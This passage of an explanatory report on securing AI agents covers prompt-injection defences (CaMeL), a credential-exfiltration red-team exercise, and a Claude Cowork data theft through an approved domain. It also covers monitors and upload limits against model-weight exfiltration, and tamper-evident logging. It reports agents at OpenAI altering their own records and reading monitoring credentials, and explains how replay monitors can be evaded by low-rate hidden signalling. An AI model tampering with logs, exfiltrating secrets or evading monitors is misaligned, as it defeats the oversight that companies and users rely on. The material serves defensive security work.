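If an outsider posts "also send me the customer list", the planning model never reads it, so the program gains no extra step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which existing branch runs, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee doesn't rely on a model recognising the attack, so a more cleverly worded injection is no more likely to break it.

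The outsider can still trick the quarantined model into returning a false address for Bob. Only a policy can stop that, such as one that blocks messages to any address found in the chat. But that policy also blocks the task when the address in the chat is correct.

This conflict reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark in which one agent delegates to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They had configured no policies, so the separation alone caused this drop. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle data it has not seen. Policies reduce the number further, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes on a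 banking benchmark.

Later work has found gaps in CaMeL and repaired some of them. When one CaMeL agent passes text to another, the recipient treats it as a trusted request, even if an outsider wrote part of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels. Across five models, injections succeeded in 12.9% of attacked runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The fix lowered task completion on the delegation benchmark by another 3.2 points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests that the attacks were too weak to test a strong model. CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a stronger argument for using it than these rates are.

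Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs. In one of their examples, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Their checker can reject a program that lacks the approval step and show the planning model which sequence of actions would break the rule, so that the model can repair the program.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking of secrets can miss information that leaks through a step the program skips, because the interpreter labels only the steps it takes. They built an alternative, and a proof checker has verified its central security theorem. On the banking benchmark, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Like the seL4 proofs, the theorem has limits, and it does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

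CaMeL protects better against outsiders than against the agent itself. If the planning model pursues a harmful aim, it can write a harmful program, and separating the data won't help. Any protection against this threat comes from CaMeL's policies, which still apply to each tool call.

### The February 2026 credential exercise

CaMeL also trusts the user's request. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, the user's request was itself the attack, and Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't give a general failure rate.

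The model's internal defences had nothing to detect because the instruction came from the user. A later model might be more likely to flag such an instruction, but an attacker could use a later model to write a more ordinary-looking prompt.

Only limits in the environment would have worked regardless of the prompt. One of them, a file boundary around the credentials, applies least privilege. Claude Code could read the credentials because the employee could, which is another case of ambient authority, and few coding tasks need them. If a task needs cloud access, an intermediary can hold the key. An attacker could still use the prompt to request harmful cloud operations within the task's permissions, but nobody could take the key and use it later.

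After the exercise, staff shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What greater skill adds to a granted permission

An agent can't misuse authority that the company never grants it, however skilled it is, because in the terms of the test it lacks a path. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, gives this as the reason for removing credentials before a task starts instead of watching for misuse afterwards.

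Withholding unneeded permissions does not stop an agent from misusing the ones its task requires. An agent allowed to edit code can introduce a fault that is hard to see, and one allowed to comment on an issue can leave text for other agents to read. A more capable agent will find more uses for the same permission, including some the engineer never considered.

The company can still limit the damage without predicting how it would happen. It can restrict how much an agent may spend, which records it may change or how many messages it may send. It can also let the agent read data without changing it, and Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly. Revoking permissions limits damage less effectively. As Zhou and Zhang point out, it blocks future requests, but it doesn't cancel one that a service has already accepted or recall information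 that someone has received.

### Policies for open-ended tasks

These bounds are easiest to set when the company knows what the agent will do. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions in advance and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has no fixed program, and its user can change the task halfway through.

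When the user who asked for a comment on GitLab issue 745 next asks for a summary of the issue, the company can clear the agent's context and work out a new policy. This is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the context stays, text from an outsider may influence the new policy. The agent might also discover that issue 745 depends on another issue and decide to summarise both. This would help the user, but the agent would be acting on text that an outsider could have written.

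Zhou and Zhang offer a workable rule for such cases. The agent may use information it finds to make choices within its existing permissions, but that information can't extend them. If the user has allowed a message to Alice, the agent may look up her address in a staff directory. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob is a request for a new permission, which only an authorized person or procedure can approve.

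Narrow permissions also require an access-control system that can express them. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, much like folders, and computes which permissions a request needs when the agent makes it. A company could then grant access to one part of a service instead of all of it, though it would still have to decide which part.

Noyan tested whether a small model could decide from the task description which permissions a task needs, with fixed code enforcing its choice. The test used 100 tasks at an imaginary company and 15 permissions, each weighted by how dangerous it is. The baseline gave every permission to every task. Limits based on the employee's department removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions, and adding the model's choice for each task raised this to 84.4%. But 23% of the tasks then lacked at least one permission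 they needed. Noyan had set 10% in advance as the limit for practical use, and no version of the model met it. The data are synthetic and the study has a single author, so the percentages may not carry over to a real company. An outsider who can alter the task description could also mislead the model into granting too many permissions.

Banning dangerous combinations of permissions did not solve the problem either. With the model switched off, Noyan's rules barred agents from having permission both to access uploaded files and to make web requests. This blocked 31% of the data department's legitimate tasks, although none of them needed both permissions. Noyan suggests applying the rule only when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

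### Why permissions keep growing

When a task fails because the agent lacks a permission, somebody has a reason to add one. An employee with a deadline will usually choose the broader setting, and nobody complains later that the agent still has the extra access.

As agents become more useful, the pressure to give them wider access grows. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows with the agents' abilities and access. Forgoing agents also means giving up more as they improve, until the benefits of wider access seem to outweigh the risk. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a serious failure falls from 1% to 0.2% a month while the possible damage grows tenfold, the expected loss doubles even though the model behaves better.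 Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in their wider use, but its account also describes its own practice, in which agents are routinely given access that could take down an internal service.

A company can slow this growth by attaching each new permission to a task instead of to the agent, so that the permission expires when the task ends. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting an agent explore with limited access first, and treating any wider access its plan requires as a separate request. Before granting the request, the engineer should add the new arrow to the graph and compute the reach again. This can reveal that a seemingly minor request, such as access to one more repository, extends the agent's reach to a second build system that runs whatever is merged there and has its own cloud credential.

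## Limiting what can leave the system

An agent has to read some data to do its work, and it may be able to send out anything it can read. How well a company can prevent this depends on how much data a thief would need to move. The weights of a leading model take up a terabyte or more. A customer database might take a gigabyte, while a password, a key or a message to another agent fits in a few dozen bytes. A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of weights for months may let a password through in a single request.

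### How long a theft takes

The time a thief needs is

T = S / (c × r)

where S is the size of the data, c is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and r is the amount the thief can send per day. One terabyte at 10 GB a day takes 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days. If the thief compresses the weights tenfold, it takes 10 days. Nobody can compress a random 32-byte key, but the same connection carries it in under a millisecond. Without compression, the times are:

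| Rate available to the thief | 32-byte key | 1 GB database | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 93 days | 250 years |
| 10 GB a day | Under a millisecond | 2.4 hours | 100 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | Under a millisecond | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |

A more skilled thief can raise c. Developers need compressed models to run quickly, but a thief can accept weights that don't work until somebody retrains them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it by retraining on about 0.01% as much text as its original training had used. The repaired model's accuracy on a general knowledge test was 1.6% lower. They call this 16-fold compression,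 though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is nearer 14-fold. They also suggest that 160-fold may be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of a rebuilt model. Many companies already run their models at two- or fourfold compression, so an engineer who uses that smaller size for S would double-count the saving by including it in c.

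Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has taken over a model's server and hides the weights in the model's replies to users. Here r is the daily output per user multiplied by the number of user accounts the thief controls and the share of the output that can carry hidden data. In their example, a text-only user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 KB. Half an hour of speech at telephone quality is about 14 MB, nearly 500 times as much. A company that adds voice to a text product may therefore greatly increase r without changing its security measures.

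A longer theft also gives the company more time to notice. If the company has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With a p of 2% (an invented figure), a 100-day theft succeeds 13% of the time and a 10-day theft 82% of the time. If nobody is watching, p is zero, and slowing the theft only delays it.

### An approved domain in Claude Cowork

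A company can block all outbound traffic by default. If no connection remains, this protects data of any size. The block has to cover background services such as DNS, which an agent used in the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause.

Most agents need at least one outside connection, so companies restrict them to an allowlist of addresses. Claude Cowork's list included the address of Anthropic's own API, because the product can't work without it. An outside party then disclosed a way to steal data through that address. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Following the instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account.

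Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function it can reach at that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Cowork needed an entry for the domain it used to call the model, but that entry also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The new filter inside the virtual machine accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, since an approved destination could otherwise make further connections on the agent's behalf.

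The software company can apply the same lesson to its package server. The server may let users search, publish and download, but the coding agent only needs to download, so a proxy could refuse everything else. But a download request contains a file name, and an agent could choose that name to carry information. At 100 bytes per request, sending a 1 GB database would take ten million requests, which a simple count would reveal, while sending a 32-byte key would take only one. If the proxy accepts only names from a fixed list, the agent can no longer write the key into a name, although its choice and timing of downloads can still convey a little information.

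An approved service may also gain new functions. Anthropic warns that a remote tool's behaviour can change after approval, so a company has to review its allowlist when a service changes as well as when a new model arrives.

### Looking for hidden data in model outputs

Content inspection means checking outgoing data for anything that shouldn't leave. A simple filter might look for long strings of digits, but a thief can turn the digits into words. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) describes a stronger filter, in which a language model measures how predictable each outgoing text is and flags the unpredictable ones. Even if 1 GB a day got past the filter, two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days to leave. An imperfect filter can therefore help protect weights, but a password is short enough to leak in a single message. A capable thief can also hide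 data in text that reads naturally, so the filter becomes less useful as models get better at writing such text.

The company can check a reply more reliably by rerunning the request that produced it. A model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. A trusted server can rerun the request with the same seed and compare the two replies token by token. Honest replies sometimes differ too, because processors round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a thief who wants to stay hidden has to keep any changes within that normal variation.

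From tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that this check leaves a thief less than 0.5% of the information in the replies for smuggling out weights. For a 1 TB model that sends out 1 TB a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. The estimate assumes that the thief has no other channel, that the log of requests is secure and that nobody has compromised the checking server.

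Replay detects a server that alters the model's replies. But if the model itself writes a password into its reply, the trusted copy is likely to write the same password, and the comparison won't reveal a problem. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. Replay is therefore not a reliable way to stop an agent from sending a secret.

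A replay system also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The 2025 work classified single tokens and left open how to combine the results over time. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested raising the alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. This rule flagged nearly every honest stream of replies and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed.

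Their replacement keeps a running score of the evidence that the server is hiding data. The score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by some factor after each reply. Suppose 10% of honest replies contain a suspicious mismatch (another invented figure). The monitor might multiply the score by 5.5 after a reply with a mismatch and by 0.5 after a reply without one. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. A server that hides data produces more mismatches, so its score tends to rise. Allowing for calibration errors, the researchers keep the chance of any false alarm to 1%, however long the monitor runs.

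The monitor caught every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. A thief who knew the seed could hide better by sending less. On one model, such a thief escaped detection in every stream of 250 replies by sending 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, sending a 32-byte key takes about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 replies of the length tested, and sending a terabyte takes about 260 trillion tokens.

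Across the four models the researchers tested, the share of tokens in honest replies that failed to match ranged from 0.4% to 1.75%. A company would therefore have to recalibrate the monitor for each new model, and whenever it changes the software or hardware that runs the model or users start asking for different things.

### The argument for upload limits

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2024) proposes limiting the total amount of data that can leave the data centre where a model runs. Because weights are unusually large, everything users need from the model over its lifetime may be smaller than the weights. If so, the developer can set the limit low enough that even a thief with full control of the servers can't send the weights out over the network.

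The argument depends on how large the weights are compared with the model's legitimate output. Greenblatt expected total output to be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, and perhaps smaller. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If users were going to generate vastly more tokens than that, it would make sense to spend more on training a better model.

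Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. If the developer could compress these to 0.1 bits per token, they would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. An experiment with small models achieved less than 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further work. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, estimated a chance of about 25% that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical theft. He thought there was about a 60% chance that the limits would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees.

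More recent estimates of the ratio are less favourable. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text per day, roughly the size of a leading model, so six months of output would be about 180 times the size of the weights. The estimate covers everything OpenAI produces, so the ratio for one model in one data centre could be lower. But a reader of the paper guesses that each data centre sends out 1–10 TB a day, compared with 1–10 TB of weights. The same reader cites Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-4 and 6 trillion for Grok-5, and extrapolates that output may have grown 16-fold in eight months. If a model's size doubles while its output grows 16-fold, and the company raises its upload limit to match, T falls to an eighth. These are rough guesses, but they show how business growth can weaken the limit without any action by an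 attacker.

A company can set a lower limit if it compresses the model's replies. It places one copy of a small model inside the protected data centre and another outside. The inside copy predicts the large model's reply, so only the parts it fails to predict need many bits, and the outside copy reconstructs the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced replies to about 3% of their size by also asking the large model for a shorter version. A terabyte of daily text would then become 30 GB. At that rate, stealing 1 TB of weights would take 33 days, or two days if the thief could compress the weights 16-fold.

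The ten bits in their title refer to a more extreme method, in which a small model sends a large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to revise its own solution. On school mathematics problems that only stronger models had solved, this corrected 23% of the small model's mistakes. When the small model answered the questions itself, it still corrected 19%, and on harder competition problems it did better this way than with the large model's answers. Most of the improvement in these tests came from the small model's extra reasoning, so ten bits from the large model are a poor replacement for its full reply.

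### Ways around an upload limit

The thief could use the data centre for distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the large one. A model a tenth of the size would take a tenth of the time to send out. Distillation requires many processors for a long time, and Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to hide. It may be easier to hide at a company whose agents already run training jobs.

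Smaller commercial models are harder to protect in this way. They have fewer weights to steal, and developers build them to serve many users cheaply, so their legitimate output is large compared with their size.

The company also has to apply the limit to the combined traffic leaving the building. If it instead allows each server 10 GB a day, a thief who controls 10,000 servers can send a different 100 MB piece of the weights from each, and the whole terabyte leaves in about 14 minutes. If ten data centres hold the same weights and each may send 10 GB a day, a thief inside all ten can steal them in 10 days, compared with 100 days from a single data centre.

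An insider can bypass the network by carrying the weights out on a storage drive. To prevent this, Greenblatt proposes a single guarded entrance, searching everyone who leaves, and having staff work in groups and watch each other. An intruder can also run the model inside the data centre without removing the weights. This does less harm than theft, because the company can shut the intruder out, but an upload limit may not prevent it.

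### The Security Level 5 draft

The Security Level 5 Task Force is a nonprofit that works out what the highest of RAND's security levels would require of AI developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft, puts model weights in enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only approved software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so the protection still applies if nobody detects the theft.

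The claim for a bandwidth limit is that the weights cannot leave over the network within T days unless the connection can carry data at a rate above r. A more capable agent can't make a slow cable faster. But if the company sets the limit in software on a fast cable, the agent can get around it by finding a flaw in that software.

For their control, Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the system, and they call for other controls where this isn't true. The assumption suits the draft's main use case, a developer whose models mostly do research inside the company and have far less to send out than a public chat service. In the draft's design, the models' written reasoning stays inside the enclave, and only the results people need leave it.

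Larger transfers between enclaves have to be made on encrypted storage devices. This could rule out training a model across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. The network limit also doesn't cover data moved this way, so its protection depends on the encryption keys and the people who carry the devices.

The draft leaves each organisation to set its own limit, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the control, even if an attacker could steal the weights in a week at one and would need ten years at the other. A reviewer should ask for the size of the weights (S), the assumed compression factor (c) and the permitted outbound rate (r), then work out how long a theft would take (T). If a company wants 1 TB of weights to take at least two years to steal, and assumes 16-fold compression,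 it can allow about 86 MB a day in total, or 8,000 bits per second.

No developer has to follow the draft, which is at version 0.1. Its acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being named doesn't imply endorsement. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote both papers on replay and the one on compressing replies. This shows that people at the company are working on the problem, but a published limit would be stronger evidence.

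Government guidance is less specific. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that calls for monitoring input and output tokens and sometimes for cutting off network access. The passage Wiley quotes is about protecting training data, and a company could follow it without limiting how fast model weights can leave its systems.

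### One-way links

Data centres may need to receive far more data than they send, and Greenblatt suggests making some cables physically one-way, with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The agent can't send anything back through such a cable, which protects small secrets as well as model weights.

The software company could deliver libraries through a one-way link and let the agent's finished change out by a separate, narrow route. A limit of 1 MB per change would leave room for ordinary edits and prevent the agent from sending out the customer database, but it wouldn't stop a key hidden in a comment. One-way links also complicate downloads, because most network software expects the receiver to confirm that data has arrived. Someone has to decide in advance what to send in, or carry requests out by another route.

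### Secrets that fit through any channel

Covert channels are hard to list, but an engineer can protect weights by limiting the total capacity of those channels. A NIST control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, requires organisations to reduce the bandwidth of known covert channels to a value they choose. According to the control, removing the channels completely usually slows the system down too much. If all covert channels together carry less than 8,000 bits per second, they stay within the two-year limit for weights, provided that nothing else leaves the system. A 32-byte key is too small for any realistic limit to protect.

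Some of an AI developer's most valuable secrets are so short that a limit on the rate of outgoing data would barely delay their theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts to examine how companies could protect the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Some of these insights fit in a few sentences, and the paper concludes that they have no natural "size defense". Participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism behind modern language models could leak through an overheard phone call. A large training system is better protected because its code takes longer to send. At 1,000 bits per second, 50,000 lines of code at 40 bytes a line (2 MB) would take about four and a half hours, while a 500-byte description of a technique would take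 four seconds.

A thief can use stolen weights at once, but a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A thief who lacks the computers, data and engineers to apply the technique could still sell it to someone who has them. Upload limits give the least protection to such techniques, which may keep their value through several model generations.

A company has to protect small secrets by controlling who can read them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information, people and systems so that few people know the whole. The same applies to agents. An agent that fixes tests doesn't need the notes on how the company trains its next model, and the ideas in those notes can't be made secret again once they leak. An intermediary can keep the agent's keys outside the sandbox, and the company can revoke a key if it leaks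 anyway.

NIST's control on exfiltration, which the Security Level 5 draft reprints, requires regular tests as well as prevention. A tester could place a 32-byte marker, a 1 GB file and a 100 GB file in the sandbox, all random data so that compression can't shrink them. The tester would then ask the strongest available model to send each one to a server the company owns, and record what arrives and how quickly. The speed of the largest transfer is a lower bound on r, because the next model may find a faster route. If only the marker arrives, the limit may be enough to protect the weights, but the company should assume that the agent can also send out any key it can read.

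## Keeping records that an agent cannot alter

If a key does leak, the company needs records of which agent read it, where the agent sent it and what else happened in the same run. The agent must not have been able to change those records.

### What an entry should contain

For the software company's coding agent, each action would get one entry:

| Field | Example | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
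| Agent and run | Agent 12, run 4,071 | Which agent acted? |
| Authority | A named developer's request, and a token for one repository | Who asked, and what did the agent have permission to do? |
| Version | The exact model, harness and sandbox image | Which other runs might have the same fault? |
| Input | Everything the model had read since its last action | What could have prompted the action? |
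| Tool call | The full command | What did the agent try to do? |
| Result | The output, an error or a refusal | What happened? |
| Number and time | Entry 58 of the run, 14:03:07 UTC | Is an entry missing? |

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner has authorised. IBM researchers carried them out in 2025 against two commercial agent products. In one product, an outsider could put instructions in a bug report that the model read but the web page didn't display. A log of the page as people saw it would have left out the cause of the agent's behaviour, so the log needs to include the raw text that reached the model. The other product had a debugging function that ran users' code without involving the model. A log of the model's calls would have missed that code,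 so the company should also record actions at the point where they execute.

Eykholt and colleagues found that ordinary logging captured an agent's effects on files, networks and other systems, but that developers did not always record what the agent had reasoned, decided and observed at each step. Large products also spread one run over several machines and services, so an investigator has to piece the run together from timestamps unless all its log entries carry the same run number.

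### A recorder outside the sandbox

Some agents at OpenAI tried to alter their own records, and an agent that gains full rights inside its sandbox can switch off a logging program there or feed it false data. The intermediary that holds the company's keys is a better place for the logging program, because the agent's requests already have to pass through it.

The recorder should write down each request before forwarding it and add the result afterwards. If something crashes in between, the log has a request with no result, so an investigator knows where to look. If the recorder can't write, it should forward nothing. Work then stops whenever the log is down, but otherwise an agent could escape recording by filling the disk.

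The entries go to an append-only log on a separate machine. That machine should not accept ordinary company logins, because an intruder may already have them. The agents at OpenAI, for example, read credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

Outside services keep records too, and the company can compare them with its own. If its log contains three changes to a repository and the code-hosting service lists four, one change bypassed the recorder.

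### A hash chain over four entries

Even a separate machine may have a flaw, so engineers also use a hash function to detect changes to the records. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same value, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find different data that gives the same value. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit values.

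In a hash chain, each entry's value depends on that entry and the previous value. Suppose a number stands for the text of each entry. A toy function adds that number to the previous chain value (zero at the start), multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. If the first entry's number is 214, then 37 × 214 = 7,918, so its chain value is 918. If the second entry's number is 583, then 37 × (918 + 583) = 55,537, so its chain value is 537.

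| Entry | Number for its text | Chain value | Chain value if entry 2 becomes 591 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | 214 | 918 | 918 |
| 2. Downloads a library | 583 | 537 | 833 |
| 3. Edits a file | 126 | 531 | 483 |
| 4. Submits the change | 940 | 427 | 651 |

Someone altered only the second entry, but all the values from there on are different. Anyone who knows that the last value should be 427 can recompute the chain and see that the log has changed. (The toy function would not stop a forger, who could easily find another text with the same value.)

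The chain gives no protection if its only copy is stored with the log. An intruder who controls the storage machine can change entry 2, recompute everything after it and leave a consistent chain. The company therefore has to send the latest chain value to a place the intruder can't reach. Suppose 100 agents each take three actions a minute. If the company sends out a value once an hour, an intruder could rewrite up to 18,000 recent entries without detection. If it sends one every minute, the maximum falls to 300, and the values add up to 46 KB a day.

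### Merkle trees and replaced keys

Checking an old entry in a chain means working through every later entry up to the saved value. A Merkle tree shortens this check. The log's keeper hashes each entry, joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until only one value, the root, remains. With four entries this takes two rounds. To check entry 2, an auditor needs the entry itself, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4, which is one extra hash for each round.

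Each round halves the number of values, so a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds. The auditor needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to check any one entry against a saved root, and doesn't have to read the other entries. A company could therefore prove to a customer what an agent did with that customer's data without revealing the agent's work for anyone else.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey dealt with a different danger in the late 1990s, that an intruder takes over the recorder itself. In their design, the recorder uses a secret key to compute a code for each entry, and nobody can compute a valid code without that key:

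1. The recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same key, K₁.
2. The recorder uses K₁ to compute the code for entry 1.
3. It hashes K₁ to produce K₂, then erases K₁.
4. It uses K₂ for entry 2, and continues in the same way.

An intruder who seizes the recorder just before entry 1,000 finds K₁₀₀₀. They can hash it to get K₁₀₀₁ and forge every entry from then on, but they can't reverse the hash to recover K₉₉₉, so they can't forge codes for the earlier entries. The trusted machine still has K₁, so it can recompute every key and check every code.

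The protection works only if the recorder erases each key and no copy survives. A snapshot of the recorder's virtual machine saved last week contains last week's key, and an intruder who finds it can compute all the keys since. Engineers should exclude the recorder from routine snapshots or keep its keys in separate hardware.

### False, missing and deleted entries

A hash chain preserves false entries just as well as true ones. If an agent reports that all the tests passed and the recorder stores that report, the chain proves only that the agent wrote it. The recorder should instead store the test program's output, taken directly from the machine that ran the tests.

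Numbering reveals a gap between two entries but not an action that never reached the recorder. An engineer can reduce this risk by removing every route out of the sandbox that bypasses the recorder. Numbering also does not reveal entries deleted from the end of a log. An intruder could delete entries 900 to 999 and claim that the run stopped at 899, and every remaining code would still be correct. To make such a deletion detectable, the recorder can regularly send the trusted machine the number of entries so far and write a closing entry when a run ends.

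None of these methods can restore a deleted log. A root saved elsewhere proves that the log existed, but only a full copy can replace it. That copy should be under a different account with different administrators, because an intruder who can delete the original could otherwise delete the copy too.

### AI attacks on cryptography in 2026

All of these methods assume that nobody can defeat the hash function. Engineers have relied on that assumption for decades while human mathematicians tested it. Stronger models might still defeat the function, either through an error in the software that computes the hashes or through a weakness in the mathematics. Claude Mythos Preview has already found such software errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and engineers can fix those with an update.

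In July 2026 the model also found mathematical weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its main results concerned two schemes:

- **HAWK** is a method for digital signatures, which prove who issued a document. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found an attack that halves the effective length of the key. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.
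- **AES** is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. It scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the version that Mythos Preview attacked has ten. The model improved the best attack on a weakened version with seven rounds, making it 200 to 800 times faster.

Each result cost roughly $100,000. Neither affected a system in use, since HAWK was only a candidate and the full AES remained unbroken. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and then withdrew its scheme from the standards process on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

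The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), considered the HAWK attack significant, partly because it needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He called the AES result a small step. An attacker would first have to obtain 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of messages of their choice, so nobody can run the attack and its advantage is only theoretical.

Green also argued that public-key methods, which include most digital signatures, are more exposed than ciphers like AES. Public-key methods need a mathematical problem with a convenient hidden structure, and too few people have studied the known problems to rule out better attacks. Designers of ciphers like AES deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. Hash functions like SHA-256 have much in common with these ciphers, so Green's argument favours them, although Anthropic also reported limited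 improvements, of less than tenfold, to attacks on the older hash function SHA-1.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, provides further evidence that models can find attacks on cryptographic schemes, though their skill is still uneven. Models found previously unreported attacks on the full versions of two schemes, KINDI and SpoC. But the tests also included a scheme whose known attack was too recent to be in the models' training data, and no model reproduced that attack under the original conditions.

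Similar progress against SHA-256 could help an agent falsify a log. Because the agent chooses part of the text in its own entries, it could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash, let the recorder store one, and substitute the other later if it gained access to the log. Finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second. An attack 800 times faster would still take more than 10¹⁶ years. If an attack halved the exponent, as happened to HAWK, the remaining 2⁶⁴ attempts would take about seven months.

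Nobody has published such an attack on SHA-256, but the company can prepare for one by using a 512-bit hash. An attack that halved the exponent would then still need 2¹²⁸ attempts, and each entry would take only 32 more bytes. The recorder can also add a fresh random number to every entry before hashing it. The agent can't know that number in advance, so it can't prepare two entries with the same hash.

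Companies often sign a Merkle root so that outsiders can verify who issued it, but public-key signatures need more caution. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the mathematics behind two standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. A review group of 21 researchers said that breaking today's encryption this way would take a "galactic" number of operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

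Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). July's reassurance about deployed systems may therefore no longer hold. The NSA did not name the systems. It called the threat significant, but in a second statement, issued with two other US bodies, it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements (*US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'*).

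A company can't wait for full information before it protects its logs, because checking an attack is slow. Mythos Preview took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. Reviewers of the November result recommend combining schemes built on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. For a log, that means signing each root with two such schemes, so that a forger has to break both.

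When the company changes its hash function, it also needs to protect the old entries. While the old function is still sound, the company should compute a new root over the whole log with the new function and save that root elsewhere. Someone who later breaks the old function still can't change an old entry without changing the new root.

### Isolation that hides the agent

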